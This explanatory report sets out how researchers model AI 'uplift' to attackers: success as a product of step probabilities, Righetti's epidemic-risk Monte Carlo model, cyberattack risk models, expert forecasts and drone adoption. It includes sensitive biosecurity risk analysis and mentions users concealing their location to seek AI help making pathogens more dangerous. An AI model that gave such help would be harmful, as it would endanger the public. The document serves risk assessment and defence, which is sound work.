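Attempts are the serious efforts that groups or individuals begin in a year. The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step, given that the attacker has completed the earlier ones. Harm per success is the average number of deaths, or another measure of damage, per successful attack. Multiplying the three gives the long-run average harm per year.

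Outcome uplift is then the change in expected harm that AI causes, after accounting for any attacks a group gives up to pursue a new kind of attack. If a group stops carrying out shootings to spend a year on a weapon that fails, it does less harm than it otherwise would have.

Suppose an invented project has five independent steps, with the chances in the table.

| Step | Without AI | AI improves knowledge | AI also doubles skill | Largest possible gain from perfecting this step alone |
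|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 3.3 times |
| Materials | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 times |
| Skill | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 5 times |
| Organisation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 times |
| Secrecy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 times |
| Chance of success | 0.75% | 2.25% | 4.5% | |

Better knowledge triples the chance of success, and doubling skill as well raises it to six times the original. With four attempts a year, the average wait for a success would fall from 33 years to 11 with better knowledge alone, and to between five and six with both.

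The last column follows because no probability can exceed 1. Improving a step that has probability p can multiply the overall chance of success by at most 1/p, so the least likely step has the most room for improvement.

Although skill is the bottleneck here, a threefold uplift in knowledge still produces a threefold uplift in outcomes. A bottleneck cancels the uplift only when it is an absolute barrier. For example, if a lone plotter has no way to get explosives, a better plan leaves the chance of a successful bombing at zero.

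Attackers may also have several ways to complete a step. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which applies the same formula to biological misuse, points out that multiplying the chances of only one way to complete each step understates the overall chance of success. In the invented project, a second, independent supplier who also delivers half the time would raise the chance of getting materials from 0.5 to 0.75, and the chance of success to about 1.1 percent. The paper also warns that automated laboratories and AI design tools could turn some physical obstacles into information problems, so that AI would improve attackers' chances at several steps at once.

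### When a few groups produce most of the successes

Real groups differ in ability. Suppose everyone still has a 0.3 chance of getting the knowledge right, but 5 percent of groups have a 0.8 chance of passing each of the other four steps, while the rest have a 0.2 chance. If all groups try equally often, 10,000 attempts produce about 61 successes by the capable groups and fewer than five by the others, so the capable 5 percent account for about 93 percent of successes.

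Doubling the weak groups' chance of completing one step doubles their successes but adds only about 7 percent to the total. Tripling their knowledge adds about 14 percent. Tripling only the capable groups' knowledge would almost triple total successes. A trial that recruits only novices would miss most of that effect.

Averages are misleading here too, because groups that pass one step tend to pass the others. The average chance of passing each of the last four steps is 0.23, and multiplying the averages gives a success rate of about 0.08 percent. The true rate is 0.66 percent, nearly eight times higher.

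Drone attacks were similarly concentrated, with the Houthis and the Islamic State responsible for 61 percent of those Haugstvedt counted. But the number of attacks depends on both how capable a group was and how often it tried, so the count cannot show that these two groups were more likely to succeed on each attempt.

Weak groups can still matter a great deal under other assumptions. If AI encouraged them to try ten times as often, total successes would rise by 62 percent. If it doubled their chances at each of the four later steps, total successes would double. Even with no change in the number of successes, total expected harm would be about 2.4 times as high if one in 50 of the weak groups' successes killed 1,000 times as many people as usual.

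The example also assumes that capable groups want to attack as much as the others do. Amodei thinks that few people able to make a biological weapon would want to use one, and *Dark Speculation* (2025) describes a similar argument by Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk. If the capable 5 percent never tried, weak groups would produce every success, and doubling their chance of completing one step would double the total instead of adding 7 percent. Estimates of uplift therefore depend heavily on whether ability and intent are correlated.

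### A model of lone attackers and epidemics

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, built a model of this kind for GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. He estimates the risk that an individual, or a group of up to five people, deliberately causes an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. His model multiplies six factors:

- the number of people with a given level of education and enough money
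- the share who could make a known virus in a working laboratory
- the share of those who would also succeed outside one, without the police stopping them
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that a release becomes an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does

Righetti drew the numbers from past plots, comparable events in other fields, interviews and surveys. He then ran the model many times with values picked at random from each factor's plausible range, a method called Monte Carlo simulation.

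Without AI, he puts the risk at 0.15 percent a year, with a 90 percent range from 0.02 to 1.4 percent. He then supposes that AI enables an extra ten in every 100 science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helps them produce workable plans for an attack. Without further safeguards, the risk rises to about 1 percent a year, with a range from 0.15 to 13 percent, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year to 14,000.

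In this scenario the number of capable people grows elevenfold, but the risk grows only sevenfold. Fewer than one in 1,000 people in the model have a doctorate in laboratory biology, yet they account for about 70 percent of the risk without AI, partly because Righetti assumes they are ten times as likely as graduates to try. AI only doubles their success rate in the laboratory. By his figures, people without such doctorates would account for about 80 percent of the risk with AI's help.

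Part of the increase comes from motive, because Righetti assumes that graduates would be twice as likely to try if they knew AI could help. Expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year when he raises only their success rate in the laboratory, to 10 percent, and below 33,000 when he raises only their likelihood of trying, to one in a million. They exceed 100,000 when he raises both.

Success also depends on how long people persist. Of the would-be attackers who put in a month of work, Righetti expects about a third to last three months and only 8 percent to last a year. Yet the forecasts he uses imply that people who work for at least a year produce 63 percent of graduates' successes. To change the total much, AI would have to help people who now give up after three to six months. The eight-week trial in Massachusetts was too short to test this.

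Motive is also the model's weakest input. Righetti found about two comparable cases in 30 years, which implies one attempt a year for every 100 million graduates. A comparison with plots against US presidents gives a rate about ten times higher, and some of the people he surveyed gave far higher rates than that. Because the model multiplies its factors, a tenfold error in motive produces a tenfold error in the final estimate, even if a trial measures skill accurately.

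Righetti's median estimate is 2,000 deaths a year, but the mean is probably higher, because multiplying uncertain numbers usually produces a range with a long upper tail. If the range follows a lognormal distribution, which is standard for such a calculation, the mean is about four times the median, or roughly 8,000 deaths a year. A decision based on expected harm should use the mean.

Six experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) reviewed the model and made their own estimates. Their median estimate of the risk was 0.1 percent a year without AI and 0.6 percent with it. These figures look close to Righetti's, but the reviewers had read a draft containing his reasoning, which may have pulled their estimates towards his. Even so, some of the reviewers' ranges did not overlap with each other.

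### Models of cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of hacking, each for a different kind of attacker and target. The models split attempts into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes in a year. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), explains how to estimate each term, first for attackers using little or no AI, and then for attackers using AI systems that reach particular benchmark scores.

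In a Delphi study of one scenario, nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and revised their numbers. For wider coverage, the team asked language models to act as experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. The human experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success. The simulated experts usually predicted less uplift than the human experts and gave their answers with more certainty.

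The AI systems of the time raised the total risk in seven of the nine models. All four terms contributed, so a study that measures only whether an attack works would miss part of the uplift, such as attackers launching more attacks or choosing more valuable victims. AI did not consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. They publish the numbers so that other experts can see where they disagree with them, as engineers do with risk estimates for nuclear power. The comparison is imperfect because attackers deliberately look for ways around safeguards, unlike the parts of a reactor. Cyberattacks happen often enough, as epidemics do not, for researchers to check some of the estimates against real events.

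### What forecasters expect

Other researchers ask people for the final probability directly. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), an early study from the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median expert estimated a 0.3 percent chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and a 1.5 percent chance if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test about solving laboratory problems.

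Most participants expected that AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 had matched them by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers implied that their risk estimate should have risen fivefold within months.

A later survey by the institute suggests that forecasters did not make such a large revision. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people how likely a similar outbreak was in 2028, and the median answer was again 0.3 percent. The participants and the exact definition of an outbreak had changed, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, people may find a test score less alarming once a model has achieved it and nothing terrible has followed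 than they did in advance.

The later survey also asked participants to predict the results of the Massachusetts trial. Virologists were the least accurate, with a median forecast that 40 percent of the AI group would complete the three central tasks, while superforecasters predicted 16 percent. The actual figure was 5.2 percent. Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. Their median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

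Parry and colleagues then asked forecasters roughly how task uplift would translate into outcome uplift. The median forecast of outbreak risk was 0.7 percent if a repeat of the trial found that 25 percent of the AI group succeeded, against 5 percent of the control group. A fivefold task uplift would thus slightly more than double the risk. This makes sense if beginners account for only part of the danger. The definition of a human-caused outbreak included laboratory accidents, which better-informed beginners would do little to increase, and trained biologists might also attack. If a third of the risk came from people whom AI made five times as likely to succeed, and the rest didn't change, the total would rise about 2.3-fold, which matches the forecast.

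MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland surveyed 272 researchers, whose estimates were much higher. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the researchers put the chance of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and mass harm by 2030 at 12 percent even with efforts to reduce the risk, and at more than 20 percent without them.

| Source | Event | Lower estimate | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
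| Righetti | Lone attacker causes an epidemic with over 10,000 deaths, per year | 0.15% without AI help | 1.0% if AI coaches beginners |
| Righetti's reviewers | The same | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Williams and colleagues | People cause an epidemic with over 100,000 deaths, in 2028 | 0.3% baseline | 1.5% if AI matches top virologists |
| Parry and colleagues | People cause an outbreak with over 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, in 2028 | 0.3% baseline | 0.7% if a trial finds fivefold uplift |
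| MIT and Queensland survey | Catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and mass harm by 2030 | 12% with mitigation | Over 20% without |

### Why the numbers disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from definitions. A risk of 0.3 percent a year adds up to about 1.5 percent over five years, an eighth of the 12 percent in the MIT and Queensland survey. But that survey also counted an event as catastrophic if it cost more than $100 billion or had "civilizational-scale intangible impacts", according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). Its category for weapons and mass harm included cyberattacks, so an attack on banks that did enough financial damage could qualify without killing anyone.

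Definitions may not explain all of it. The researchers gave 18 of the 24 risks in the survey at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe within five years. If those 18 risks were independent, even 10 percent each would mean about an 85 percent chance of at least one catastrophe. The risks overlap, so the combined chance would be lower, but people who judge 24 risks one at a time may not notice the combined chance their answers imply.

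Experts also disagree when they answer the same question. In the first round of the survey by Parry and colleagues, a quarter of participants put the risk of an outbreak at 0.005 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 1 percent or more, at least 200 times as high. The range narrowed after participants saw the trial results and each other's forecasts. Some may have learned from the evidence, and others may have moved towards the other participants' forecasts.

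Estimates of what safeguards can achieve depend on strong assumptions. Williams and colleagues asked the experts to imagine that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Their median estimate of the risk was 1.25 percent a year. It fell to 0.4 percent with better protection against misuse of the models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, which would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. The lower estimate also depends on frontier models being closed, so that nobody can download them. The benefit would be smaller if open-weight models became equally capable.

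AI systems now make such forecasts too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard that combines the answers of four leading models. In September the combined forecast was a 6 percent chance that by 2050 AI will cause a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. A panel of human experts had put the chance at 2 percent a few months earlier. The individual models ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 percent. One AI system matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark in July, but researchers can score a forecaster only on questions with known answers, and these include no AI catastrophes. The forecast also covers every way AI might cause such a catastrophe, so we can learn little from it about armed groups.

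All of these forecasts are hard to check because they concern rare events. Righetti mentions a 2005 survey in which experts saw a 50 percent chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. Whether that forecast came true depends on what counts as such an attack. Insurgents in Iraq used chlorine in bombs in 2006 and 2007, but nobody carried out the kind of mass-casualty attack most people associate with these weapons.

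### What the drone record can add

The drone record is most useful for estimating the number of attempts, which depends on how many groups will take up a technology, how soon, and whether they will do so separately or together.

The drone record gives two very different adoption lags. ISWAP's lag with armed drones was 12 years. The same lag counted from ChatGPT's release would put armed groups' regular use of AI in late 2034, but ISWAP was using chatbots about ten years before that. Several groups went from their first known effort with drones to regular attacks in two to four years. This shorter lag is the better guide once a group has decided it wants a technology, but it would be a poor guide to a weapon that requires skills no consumer product supplies.

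Drone attacks are concentrated in a few groups, so when a risk model accounts for the share of adopters, it should give heavy users their own category rather than multiply the number of armed groups by the activity of a typical one. Righetti makes a similar split between people with doctorates and everyone else.

Ties between groups affect when they adopt a technique as well as how many adopt it. Suppose ten groups each have a 10 percent chance of adopting a technique in a given year. If they decide independently, an average of one group adopts it per year, and about one year in three has no adoptions. If they all copy a single leader, the average is the same, but no group adopts it in nine years out of ten, and all ten adopt it in the other. Chávez and Swed's finding that affiliations were the strongest predictor of drone adoption makes the second pattern more plausible than the first. Kempkey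 and colleagues, who rate probabilities in words, also expect the transfer of capabilities and AI-assisted planning to account for most of the increase in expected harm from catastrophic terrorism. They are less sure about AI that helps attackers coordinate.

The drone record cannot supply the other terms in a risk model for a mass-casualty weapon, such as how many deaths an epidemic would cause, how often beginners would succeed in a laboratory, or how many people want to kill indiscriminately on that scale. It does not even give a success rate for drones, because so many failures went unrecorded. Criminal cases offer a little evidence about the difficulty of getting materials and keeping a plot secret, since many plotters met an undercover agent while looking for explosives. But a biological attacker would need different supplies, and the police would have different chances to notice.

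### What should change an estimate

An observation is strong evidence of large uplift only if it would be much less likely with small uplift. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AI gives attackers a large uplift. A finding four times as likely with large uplift as with small should raise their estimate to 50 percent. Learning that an attacker had a chatbot account should barely change the estimate, since so many people have one.

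| Part of the estimate | Observations that should raise it | Observations that should lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | More people buy supplies or begin work on mass-casualty weapons after getting help from AI | AI use keeps spreading, but the number of serious projects does not grow |
| Knowledge | Dated records show a plotter who was stuck, failed with other sources and got further with a model | Plotters' search histories show that they found the same answers elsewhere |
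| Skill | A larger laboratory trial with current models finds that beginners succeed several times as often as the control group | Such a trial rules out a large effect, including for people who work for several months |
| Materials | Investigators find that AI helped plotters obtain restricted supplies or replace them | Tests show that suppliers catch most suspicious orders |
| Organisation | Groups without foreign trainers build effective AI teams | Regular use stays limited to groups with instructors |
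| Secrecy | AI-assisted plots reach a late stage before anyone notices | AI companies' reports lead to more early arrests |
| Harm per success | Groups that adopt AI become deadlier than similar groups that do not | Their attacks become cheaper or more frequent but no deadlier |
| Spread | Several groups copy one group's successful use of AI within months | A publicised success finds few imitators |
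| Safeguards | Open-weight models match the best closed models at diagnosing failed experiments | Developers find ways to keep dangerous skills out of open-weight models |

A repeat of the Massachusetts trial would be especially informative because forecasters have already predicted the result. Their median prediction for the AI group was 7 percent in 2026 and 11 percent in 2030. A result of 25 percent would be far above both, and the survey shows roughly how much it should change their estimate of the risk.

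Company reports are harder to interpret. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, notes that Anthropic recently disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking its model Claude for help making pathogens or toxins more dangerous. These requests might be early signs of attempts, or they might come from legitimate researchers in places where Claude is not available. Five cases are too few to show a trend, but regular counts that include what the users did next could show one.

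A decade without a human-caused epidemic should lower estimates of the risk only slightly. The chance of such a decade would be 97 percent if the risk were 0.3 percent a year, and still 86 percent if the risk were five times as high.
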